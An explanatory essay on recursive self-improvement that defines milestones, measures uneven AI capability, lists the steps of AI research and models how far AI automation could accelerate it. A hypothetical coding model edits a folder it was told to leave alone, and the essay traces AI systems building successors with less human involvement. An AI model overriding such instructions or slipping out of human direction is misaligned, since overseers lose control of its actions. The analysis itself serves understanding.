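# Recursive self-improvement: what the first AI system to automate AI research must be able to do, and whether it could stay unevenly capable

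## What recursive self-improvement and uneven capability mean

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems make better AI systems, and each improvement makes them more capable of producing the next. The idea dates from the 1960s and stayed speculative for half a century. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that by late 2026 startups had formed to pursue it and the major AI companies had it very much in mind. But AI systems have uneven abilities. They match experts on some tasks and fail on others that most people find easy, so the first system able to drive RSI may be far from good at everything.

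### From Good's machine to a research organisation

The classic argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine is "the last invention that man need ever make". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes the fuller text, which includes the condition that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to control it.

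Good's premise is much stronger than the conclusion requires. Good assumed a machine that beats people at everything, but the argument uses only its ability to design machines. A machine with that ability and few others would start the process just as well. Good also thought that computers and people had different strengths, with computers faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people more imaginative. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no reason in that passage why the improvements should stay as large. A series of ever better machines might not amount to an explosion, because each improvement might be smaller than the last or take longer to find.

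Inside an AI company, the system that improves is a whole research organisation made up of models, staff, tests and computers. The model writes training code, runs experiments, produces practice material and grades answers. The company uses this work to train a successor, which takes over the same jobs with more skill. The model does not usually edit itself, although popular accounts still picture a single program at work on itself. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), for example, describes RSI as a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance.

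Some of this was routine by mid-2025. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, held in July 2025 with researchers from the leading companies. One company employee there described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built alone. These environments changed what the next model would train on, but did not change the model that made them.

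In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) divide the sources of AI progress into computing power (with the data to match) and software. They use "software" to mean a model's architecture, the training algorithm, the choice of data, and the "scaffolding", which is the code around a model that lets it use tools or work in a team. Today people make most of the decisions in software research. If AI systems made them instead, there would be a feedback loop in which better software makes better AI researchers, which then make better software.

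An AI system that builds another AI system is not necessarily improving itself recursively. Conitzer tried a small version as an ordinary user, asking a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could in its own environment. The system did this from a single prompt, and when asked for improvements it tried and evaluated several, with some success. But the resulting model was far less capable than the system that trained it, so it could not have taken over that system's role. Wen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, where repeated optimisation counts as recursive only once a gain strengthens the capacity to produce later gains. Their survey found systems that do this in limited settings, but none whose improvement reliably accelerates.

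### Three milestones that share a name

People use "RSI" for quite different events. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly keeps "RSI" for the case where no human intervention is needed, and calls the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation". But OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs" of RSI in existing systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026). At an October 2026 event, Conitzer joined a working group that was to list conditions for going ahead with RSI, and the members soon realised they had to define the term more clearly. Does it count if people still do some of the steps, or only supply hardware, or only approve what the AI proposes?

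Distinguishing three events clears up much of the confusion. Partial automation means AI does much of the research work, and full automation means it does all of it. In self-sustaining acceleration, progress keeps getting faster because of the self-improvement loop, without extra hardware or staff. When this happens through software alone, Eth and Davidson call it a software intelligence explosion.

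AI can do most of a laboratory's research work while progress still depends on people. Suppose AI agents write all of a laboratory's code, run its experiments and draft its analyses, which together make up 95% of the working hours. Forty people still decide which experiments get computing time, because the agents choose badly. Without those people, the agents would fill the computers with pointless experiments and progress would stop, so the research is only partially automated.

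Now suppose the next model chooses well and the forty people leave, so the laboratory is fully automated. Its first doubling of research speed takes 12 months. Each doubling makes it work twice as fast, but suppose that, as the easy ideas run out, each also needs three times as much research as the one before. The second doubling then takes 12 × 3 ÷ 2 = 18 months and the third takes 27, so progress slows despite full automation. If each doubling instead needs only one and a half times as much research as the one before, the doublings take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, and progress accelerates without human help. The automation is identical in both cases. Eth and Davidson similarly treat acceleration as depending on whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns, and they read the historical data as favouring feedback.

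Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants talked past each other because they had different versions of this story in mind. Some expected an explosion, while others thought automation would go far before capabilities levelled off. Others reasoned from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole. In the "expanding pie" version, researchers keep discovering that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Research may then move very fast while people stay central to it.

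The expanding pie shows that the milestones do not have to arrive in order. Acceleration could begin while people still hold some of the jobs. Anthropic argues similarly that it expects compounding acceleration from automating the rest of research, even if its model Claude never acquires good research taste, meaning judgement about which problems are worth pursuing and which results to trust. If that is right, a system with a real weakness in research could still start recursive self-improvement. However, the argument draws on the company's own experience, and it depends on how much the few remaining human tasks slow everything else.

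The share of work that AI does is a poor measure of how close a company is to full automation. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, but people still chose most of the goals. In a 2026 essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests asking how far output would fall if the people vanished. For example, a modern farm would probably lose well over 90% of its yield without its machines, but it would lose all of it without people, because the machines do not run the farm by themselves.

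Cotra marks three points on this scale. A field reaches "adequacy" when AI systems alone can make any progress, however slow. It reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would hurt progress more than removing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse. Cotra sets the threshold for full automation of AI research a little beyond parity, when the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. Cotra judged that AI research had probably not reached even adequacy, and that agents left alone would get badly stuck within weeks, but did not think this was obvious. No company will remove its researchers to test this, so outsiders have to infer the answer from what the systems can and cannot do.

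### Jaggedness and how to measure it

A system's capability profile is its record across many kinds of task. The profile is jagged, or uneven, when the system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find about equally hard. The word comes from a 2023 study of AI's effect on knowledge workers' productivity, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described the limit of AI's abilities as a "jagged frontier". The tasks AI could take over were not simply the ones workers thought were easier, so a worker could not safely assume that a system that had managed a hard task would manage an easier one.

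*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Google DeepMind, traces the observation that AI capabilities are uneven, or jagged, to Moravec's paradox of 1988, when machines that reasoned at a superhuman level struggled with perception that people find effortless. The preprint adds a way to quantify this unevenness.

A measure of jaggedness depends on the baseline, and Morris and colleagues use human performance. People's abilities are also uneven, both individually and on average. The researchers therefore call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern, and jagged to the extent that they depart from it. Being bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers without tools doesn't make a model jagged, because people are bad at it too. A model that outperforms people by the same margin at every task has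 zero jaggedness.

The calculation starts with a standardised score for each task. Let x be the model's result, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's results spread. Then

z = (x − μ) / σ

gives the model's distance from the average person in units of human spread. Very large scores would swamp everything else, so the method clips z at a limit C, for example 3. Anything above 3 counts as 3, and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores across all N tasks:

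J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their mean. J runs from 0, for a perfectly smooth profile, up to C. The trend ΔJ is the new model's J minus the old one's, so a negative value means that the profile is getting smoother.

Morris and colleagues work this through for two generations of Google's Gemini on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles.

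| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Mean | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model improved on both tests, and more on the weak one, so ΔJ is about −0.6. Two tasks are far too few to show that Gemini became smoother in general, and the preprint presents the figures only as an illustration. The tests also use different baselines. The mathematics score compares the model with people who sat a selective competition, so that peak would look higher in a comparison with ordinary adults.

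A problem that matters more for RSI is that clipping can make the index J fall when a model's abilities become more uneven. Suppose a model scores 6 on coding and −1 on some neglected skill, and its successor scores 12 and 0. The true gap has grown from 7 to 12. But after clipping at 3, the pairs become (3, −1) and (3, 0), and J falls from 2 to 1.5. Unclipped scores on each task are therefore a better way to detect an AI researcher with great but narrow ability.

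The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Morris and colleagues describe three possible lists: ten to twenty broad abilities drawn from the psychology of human cognition, such as memory and reasoning; practical skills, of which the European catalogue has about 14,000; and the tasks people actually use AI for. For RSI, the useful list is one of practical skills confined to AI research, because J gives every task equal weight, so a valley in cookery would count as much as a valley in experimental design. Morris and colleagues also note that a peak in coding speeds up AI development only if coding was the bottleneck.

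### How a model comes by its abilities

Language models acquire most of their abilities in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have given the actual next token a slightly higher probability. Developers don't have to choose the resulting abilities one at a time. The text contains French, chess commentary and computer programs, and a model has to learn something of each to predict all of it well. Eth and Davidson give the example of GPT-3, which was essentially a larger GPT-2 trained on more text of the same general kind. GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text, but GPT-3 could write working code and translate between languages.

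Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and is much more selective. Developers pick a task, the model makes many attempts at it, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is easiest when the task is verifiable, meaning that the result can be scored easily and reliably, for example by measuring whether code runs faster. Developers direct training data, reward signals, money and staff time to some abilities and not to others, and together these make up the optimisation pressure on an ability.

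Pretraining, then, plausibly raises the whole profile, and reinforcement learning raises peaks on it. Morris and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis that developers could test by computing J at successive stages of training. An ability that nobody trains for may stay weak, depending on how far training on other tasks carries over to it. AI research is a likely place for a peak because much of it is code, and the people who build the models know the work well and want help with it.

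Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about how capable a system that can automate AI research would be in other fields. Some thought it self-evident that such a system would succeed at many other things. Others expected it to fall far short elsewhere until someone paid for the data and adaptation each new field needs.

Anyone judging a particular system therefore has to ask what the first system to drive RSI must be able to do, and how uneven its abilities can be. Good's "all the intellectual activities" is a stronger requirement than the argument needs. The system might be superb at AI research and poor at nearly everything else. It might even be poor at some part of AI research and still drive RSI.

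## List the tasks in AI research and what each requires

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, improves through many separate changes to its code, data and training. Many people work on each change before it reaches users. Following one change from start to finish makes it clearer what an AI system would have to do to replace those people.

### One improvement, from idea to release

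Suppose a company's coding model stops following early instructions during long sessions. A user tells it at the start to leave the payments folder alone, and four hours later it edits the folder. A researcher picks this problem over twenty other complaints. She suspects that the training data contains too few sessions in which an early instruction matters late, and plans to train two small copies of the model, one with extra sessions of this kind and the other with the same amount of extra ordinary data. Without the second copy, any gain might come from more training alone.

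Colleagues write the training code and build several thousand practice sessions, each with a small program that checks whether the model obeyed. The runs crash twice because of a faulty machine. When they finish, the copy trained on the new data breaks fewer instructions, but it also attempts less, which may fully explain the improvement. The team has to work out whether it does, and then whether to pay for a test that costs fifty times as much. If the larger test succeeds, the company includes the new data, along with dozens of other changes, in the training of its next main model. Someone must then evaluate that model as a whole, since changes that help separately can undermine each other when combined.

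OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same sequence. Researchers at the company design improvements, write evaluations, build infrastructure for large-scale tests, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the successful ideas to a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole loop.

The table breaks the work into ten steps. The waiting times are rough estimates and vary a lot between projects. The longest technical delay is training a new leading model, which *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts at about three months. Adjusting an existing model takes much less time.

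| Step | Ability needed | Wait for feedback | How easily the result is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a problem | Research taste; knowledge of what the model lacks | Months | Hard: nobody learns what the rejected problems would have yielded |
| Form a hypothesis | Reasoning about causes; knowledge of earlier work; sometimes originality | Days to weeks | Hard before the experiment, easier after it |
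| Design the experiment | Isolating one cause; choosing a scale that is cheap but still informative | Days to weeks | Partly: a reviewer can spot a missing control, but not whether a small result will hold at full size |
| Write the code | Programming inside a large existing codebase | Seconds to hours | Easy: the tests pass or fail |
| Build data or training environments | Inventing realistic tasks, and checks that a model cannot cheat | Hours for faults, weeks for the effect on a model | Mixed |
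| Run and debug at scale | Knowledge of large computer clusters; constant monitoring | Minutes to days | Mostly easy: the run crashes or it does not |
| Interpret the results | Statistics; suspicion of convenient explanations | Days to months | Hard: a wrong reading can look fine until a later experiment fails |
| Decide whether to continue | Weighing this project against other uses of the same computers | Weeks to months | Hard: an abandoned project produces no further evidence |
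| Merge the change | Careful integration; foreseeing clashes with other changes | Hours for tests, about three months for a full training run | Mixed |
| Evaluate the new model | Devising tests; knowing what the tests miss | Hours for standard tests, months for real use | Mixed |

Coding and cluster work give quick, clear signals of success, so they suit reinforcement learning better than choosing problems or abandoning projects, where the signals are slow or absent. A company that trains its models on whatever it can score will therefore tend to get models that are good at engineering before it gets models that are good at directing research. Even in engineering, some errors are hard to detect. For example, a bug that leaks test answers into the training data doesn't cause a crash or a failed test, and it makes the experiment look successful.

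The steps also nest inside one another. A researcher who finds a strange bug while testing an idea has to guess the cause, design a small experiment to check the guess and interpret the result, so an afternoon of debugging can involve most of the steps in the table. A system that debugs well therefore already forms some hypotheses, over short time spans and with quick feedback.

### Where the hours go

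The description of research as nested loops comes from *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024). Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research group Epoch AI. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, though these seemed to take little dedicated time. One of the six pointed out that a bad choice of topic affects the entire project.

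This makes hours a misleading guide to importance. OpenAI classified its researchers' coding agents' output by type of research work and found that only a minimal share of the text was high-level planning. The same would be true of a human research group, because it takes one sentence to drop a project and thousands of lines to code it. OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is much better evidence about who does the planning.

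Owen also sorted the tasks by how easily the interviewees thought AI could take them over. They expected writing first versions of experiments, debugging and monitoring training runs to be easier, and high-level planning and analysing results to be harder. Opinion was divided, or the prospects were unclear, on detailed experiment plans, making existing systems faster, and organising training across many machines. The interviewees named five obstacles: reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Deep reasoning meant, for example, foreseeing how one design decision would affect distant parts of a system.

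The boldest of these forecasts proved the most accurate. Two of the eight interviewees expected that within five years agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments. Less than two years later, Anthropic reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Making code faster, one of the disputed tasks, has become one of AI systems' strongest skills. People still mostly do the tasks that the interviewees rated as harder. This fits both the view that AI is working its way up the list and will reach those tasks next, and the view that they are different in kind from the tasks AI can already do.

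Eight interviews are too few to establish what a whole industry does, and later task lists are much more detailed. Epoch AI found the tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, far too broad for this purpose. The nearest occupation has fifteen tasks, the first of which is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. In June 2026 Epoch AI published its own list for AI research, which divides the work into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. According to Envisioning's summary, Epoch AI also objects that popular measures, such as the length of task a model can finish, are easy to collect but don't describe what the research consists of.

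Anthropic went further and catalogued its own work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and messages of July 2026 and arranged them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. The length of that list suggests that a single row of the ten-row table, such as "run and debug at scale", may cover dozens of jobs, and a system could do most of them and still fail at one.

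### Doing a task, choosing the method, choosing the goal

"Writing code" can mean anything from carrying out a specified task to deciding what a company should build. Anthropic describes this range by how its own employees' responsibilities grow. Newcomers carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. With experience, they receive a goal and choose the method, for instance to find out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people choose the goals.

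Claude has mostly reached the level of choosing methods. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of two or three days. Claude worked out how to investigate, but someone else had already chosen the problem. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's choice of goals, in engineering as much as in research.

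The workshop report by Toner and colleagues uses a different ranking, based on type of work, that rises from software and hardware engineering to conducting experiments, then ideation, then strategy and leadership. The bottom two levels are roughly the job of a research engineer, and the top two that of a research scientist. The levels overlap, according to the report, since designing a new software system can demand more than running a simple experiment.

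The two ladders work best as a grid, with one as the rows and the other as the columns. "AI can do the engineering" might mean that it writes whatever code people ask for, or that it decides which systems the laboratory needs. Only the second would let the laboratory do without engineering managers. Similarly, an AI system may be able to interpret a result when a person asks whether the control was adequate, but never raise that question itself.

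How much help a system needs also matters. OpenAI looked at tasks that its agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. In over half of them, a person had stepped in at least once, so the success rate alone would overstate what the agents did on their own.

Toner and colleagues list three abilities that high levels of automation probably require across the steps of research. The first is staying on course through tasks that would take a person months. The second is handling messy work, where the instructions are vague, there is a lot of background information and success is hard to measure. The third is learning new facts and skills on the job. A researcher who has spent a year on a team knows which experiments failed and which colleague's numbers to double-check. The models of mid-2025 could draw only on their training and their prompts, so someone had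 to write such knowledge down for them.

### Disagreement about the indispensable steps

Researchers mostly agree on the list of tasks, but they disagree about which ones an AI system could do badly or leave out and still advance the field. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the fullest record of this disagreement. It is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Fifteen of them distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI.

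Whether the loop needs original ideas depends on what drives progress. A professor in the study saw most of the job as a huge search through the settings that affect a model. The professor thought AI could run that search with enough computing power, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A PhD student in the study disagreed, and doubted that language models of the time could produce an idea that changes the field. Anthropic sides with the professor, arguing that inventions like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that in between people scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

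Anthropic is probably right that most weeks of AI research don't require original ideas. But its argument covers only the periods between big ideas, and nobody knows how long AI could keep improving through incremental fixes alone. If it could do so for several generations of models, the first system to automate AI research could start without originality. Anthropic acknowledges that progress might level off until somebody finds a replacement for the Transformer.

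Two of the interviewees said instead that the scarce skill is telling good ideas from bad, since AI systems can produce ideas by the thousand. The PhD student added that models might struggle with this because they tend to learn what is typical of their data, while most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Experts with decades of experience also find it hard to judge ideas. A scientist at a leading AI company said that a model must be able to evaluate and rank its own answers before it can improve by itself, and argued that once it can, human time no longer limits progress.

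The more expensive experiments are, the more a system needs good judgement about which ideas to test. If a laboratory has a thousand ideas, ten of them good, and a fair test costs $1,000, it can test them all for $1 million without having to choose among them. If the ideas can only be tested in large training runs at $1 million each, testing them all costs $1 billion, so someone has to choose. Poor judgement is therefore a much more severe handicap in decisions about the main training run than in work that small models can settle. In eleven of the interviews by Field and colleagues, participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit on automated research.

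One of Owen's interviewees defended even coding as a human task, arguing that in truly new work, researchers discover all the decisions an idea involves by writing the code, and need that knowledge later when something goes wrong. This is a good objection to a laboratory where AI writes all the code and people interpret the results, but it is much weaker against a system that does both, provided that whatever interprets the results has access to the decisions made while coding.

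A model that had only read the literature would also lack some more mundane skills. One of Owen's interviewees spent much of their time on faults in large computer clusters, which research papers never mention, and another had reverse-engineered a chip's hardware to write faster code for it. The companies' own logs and chat messages are full of such knowledge, so it looks like a frontier laboratory can close this gap but an outsider can't.

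Participants' views varied somewhat with their employer. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company staff have watched internal systems improve, and they also work for firms that gain from optimism. Academics said their own culture rewards scepticism. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 accepted, ten of whom came through personal networks and recommendations, so the participants' reasons are more useful than the counts, which can't represent the opinion of the field.

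### Where to draw the finishing line

Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected AI to develop from an assistant into a more independent developer. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages, in which AI first speeds up human research, then collaborates with people who still set the overall direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. The best-known milestones fall at different points along this path, and some of their names suggest more capability than their definitions require.

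OpenAI's "research intern" is the most modest goal. It is a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an expert several days. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached this goal. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which chief executive Sam Altman called "a legitimate AI researcher", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI describes this system as working under human supervision too, so it could meet the description while people still choose its research goals.

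AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from judgement. Its "Automated Coder" milestone is the full automation of coding. An automated researcher has to come later because it also needs the research taste to decide what the code should be for. A laboratory with only an Automated Coder could hand over the coding tasks in the table but would still need people to pick the experiments.

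Eth and Davidson set a much higher bar with "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation", or ASARA, which handles the whole cycle from formulating research questions to refining the new model. In the wording Field and colleagues quote, such a system could replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In their own interviews, Field and colleagues used the same acronym for any system that contributes meaningfully to building frontier models. This looser definition let interviewees describe the future in their own terms, but AI systems already meet it. Expert forecasts of when ASARA will arrive are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the experts were given.

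Anthropic measures automation with a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. Leading a task means completing most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, Associated Press). One instance of Claude studied how each task gets done and another assigned the level of automation, so the 26% figure depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own work.

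The strict version of ASARA is the safest definition of full automation, but AI research could accelerate substantially before any system meets it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

### What the software loop can do without

None of the ten steps requires a body, because the research happens on computers, though people may have to replace a broken machine in the data centre. The steps also don't require the skills of most human professions, such as writing good fiction, arguing a case in court, nursing a patient or running a restaurant.

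Evaluation could require skills from outside AI research, depending on what the company wants to improve. A company that wants its next model to write better novels needs someone to judge novels, but one that wants only a better AI researcher can keep the evaluation within AI research. A company that cared only about speed could therefore keep the list of required skills very short.

AI research also requires some less technical abilities. Six of Owen's eight interviewees stressed communication, mostly informal talk within a project, and seven mentioned studying other people's work. A thousand agents that cannot tell each other what they have found will repeat each other's experiments. Toner and colleagues count raising money, hiring people, and buying or renting computers among the things AI research depends on, but people can keep doing these while AI does the science.

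The list of tasks grows if AI also improves and produces its hardware. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI also does the research and design work of companies such as chip designer Nvidia, manufacturer TSMC and equipment maker ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

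Chip technology, as defined here, covers only the intellectual work, so it needs no robots. It is still harder to automate than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside firms that AI laboratories do not control, so there is less training data. The tasks are also more varied, and many experiments must be done in the physical world, which makes automatic scoring difficult. In software research, the laboratories own the workflow, can generate the data themselves and get results sooner. Chip production also requires dexterity, construction and a large part of heavy industry, and Davidson and colleagues expect it to be automated last.

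The delays also grow. A new model takes three months, while new chip technology takes many months to get into the factories and produce a large enough stock of chips. Making as many chips as already exist would take around a year at recent growth rates, and building a new factory takes years.

Automating a longer list of tasks does raise the chance of sustained acceleration. Davidson and colleagues put the odds at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software with chip technology, and 90% with chip production added, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation or war. The odds rise because better chips and more chips keep adding computing power after the easy software ideas have run out. These are judgements based on patchy historical data, and by giving 50% for software alone, the researchers come close to saying they don't know. Still, the estimates suggest a trade-off, because the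 software-only loop, which a narrow system could drive, would start soonest and run fastest but is also the most likely to stall.

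## Work out how much one weak task slows the whole

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and AI learns to do 90% of the work instantly. The project still takes one week, because people do the other 10% at their old speed, and making the AI better at its 90% would not shorten it further. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share α of the work instantly, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is 2 for half the work, 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%. If the AI is only ten times as fast as people, its 90% takes 0.9 weeks, the project takes 1.9 weeks, and the speed-up is about 5.3.

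Anthropic has already run into this limit. As Claude wrote more code, human review became the bottleneck. The company now has Claude review proposed changes too, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which still leaves two thirds for somebody else to find.

Research can often be done with different mixes of work, although Amdahl's law assumes a fixed mix. Where experiments need few resources, for instance, more testing can make up for poor judgement. How much a weakness slows research therefore depends on how far plentiful AI work can substitute for scarce human work.

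### How far plentiful work makes up for scarce work

Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. At σ = 0, the two kinds are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are worthless on their own. Extra work of one kind helps when σ is between 0 and 1, but it can fully replace the other kind only when σ is above 1.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research using similar factors. Earlier models mostly measured research effort as a single number, so enough weak researchers could always match a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible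 because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. AI can do a share α of them, which is its coverage, and only people can do the rest. L is the human staff. X is the AI labour, counted in researchers' worth of work, and it equals the available computing power times efficiency, the output that one unit of computing power yields. The company assigns people and AI wherever they add most. While AI labour is plentiful (precisely, while α is below X ÷ (L + X)), all the people move to the tasks that AI can't do, and research capacity is

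R = [ α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the AI term shrinks towards zero as AI labour grows. That leaves a ceiling, which depends only on the staff and on the share of tasks they still have to do:

R_max = L · (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 the ceiling is L ÷ (1 − α), which is Amdahl's law again. Tadepalli's main calculation uses σ = 0.61, which makes the ceiling rise much faster as coverage increases. The table gives research capacity as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone.

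| AI labour, as a multiple of human staff | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited (the ceiling) | 5.9 | 366 | about 134,000 |
| Unlimited, with σ near 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |

At half coverage, extra AI labour soon stops helping because the tasks AI can't do limit total capacity. At 90% coverage, a laboratory with AI labour equal to ten times its staff has a capacity of 11, which is the sum of the people and the AI. That is far below the ceiling of 366, but better coverage would add almost nothing. The laboratory would need AI labour equal to about 700 times its staff to get halfway to the ceiling.

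Ratios of that size are conceivable. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

The value of σ is much less certain. Nobody has estimated it for AI research, so Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from Epoch AI's economic model of automation. Other economic models use 0.5 or 0.67. At 90% coverage, the ceiling would be 100 with the first value and about 1,070 with the second. Because the choice of σ can change the ceiling tenfold, anyone who quotes a single ceiling should also give the σ used.

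### Two conditions for an explosion

A large speed-up isn't yet an explosion, because research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. In Tadepalli's model the level of technology, A, grows at the rate

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant, λ (at most 1) allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better technology raises efficiency in proportion to A^η, and it shrinks the human-only share of tasks, which equals A^(−μ). With staff and computers fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these returns exceed 1:

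- Efficiency returns: λη ÷ β
- Coverage returns: λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Coverage returns, which Tadepalli calls capability returns, are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of research.

The table shows why efficiency and coverage can't replace each other. A laboratory that improves only its efficiency moves down a column until it reaches the ceiling, where the remaining human tasks limit its speed. Economists call this the Baumol effect. A laboratory that improves only its coverage moves along a row. It has to spread the same computers over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power, and capacity never exceeds L + X.

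Tadepalli estimates both returns from past growth rates. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year and AI efficiency about 2.5-fold, so efficiency returns are 1.07, barely enough. For coverage, Tadepalli uses the growth in models' time horizon, the length of task they complete with 50% success, and counts only the 46% of that growth due to software. Coverage returns are then 3.45, so each doubling of research raises the ceiling about elevenfold.

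Both figures are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37%, coverage grew fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to give one. The efficiency figure pools four estimates. Used alone, the lowest would give returns of about 0.1 and the highest about 1.4. Efficiency was the lower of the two figures in 80% of draws, which is a firmer result. If the model is right, the most likely obstacle to an explosion is the cost of running AI researchers rather than the tasks they can't do.

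### What the calculation leaves out

That conclusion depends on an assumption that removes most jaggedness. Tadepalli ranks research tasks by how long they take a person, and assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. A real model may finish a week-long optimisation job but fail at a decision that takes a research director an hour. If failures like that persist, coverage could stall even as time horizons keep growing.

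If automation stalls at 95% of tasks, the ceiling stops rising and no explosion can last. But that ceiling is about 2,200 times the human-only level at σ = 0.61, and 20 times that level even with σ near 0. A permanent weakness in research could therefore rule out endless acceleration but still allow a very large speed-up.

The model also doesn't properly represent tasks that AI does badly. It treats poor work as low efficiency, as if more AI labour could always make up for it, so the problem of the students and Alec Radford arises within each task too. Similarly, it would treat an AI that chose research directions better than any person as only more efficient. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

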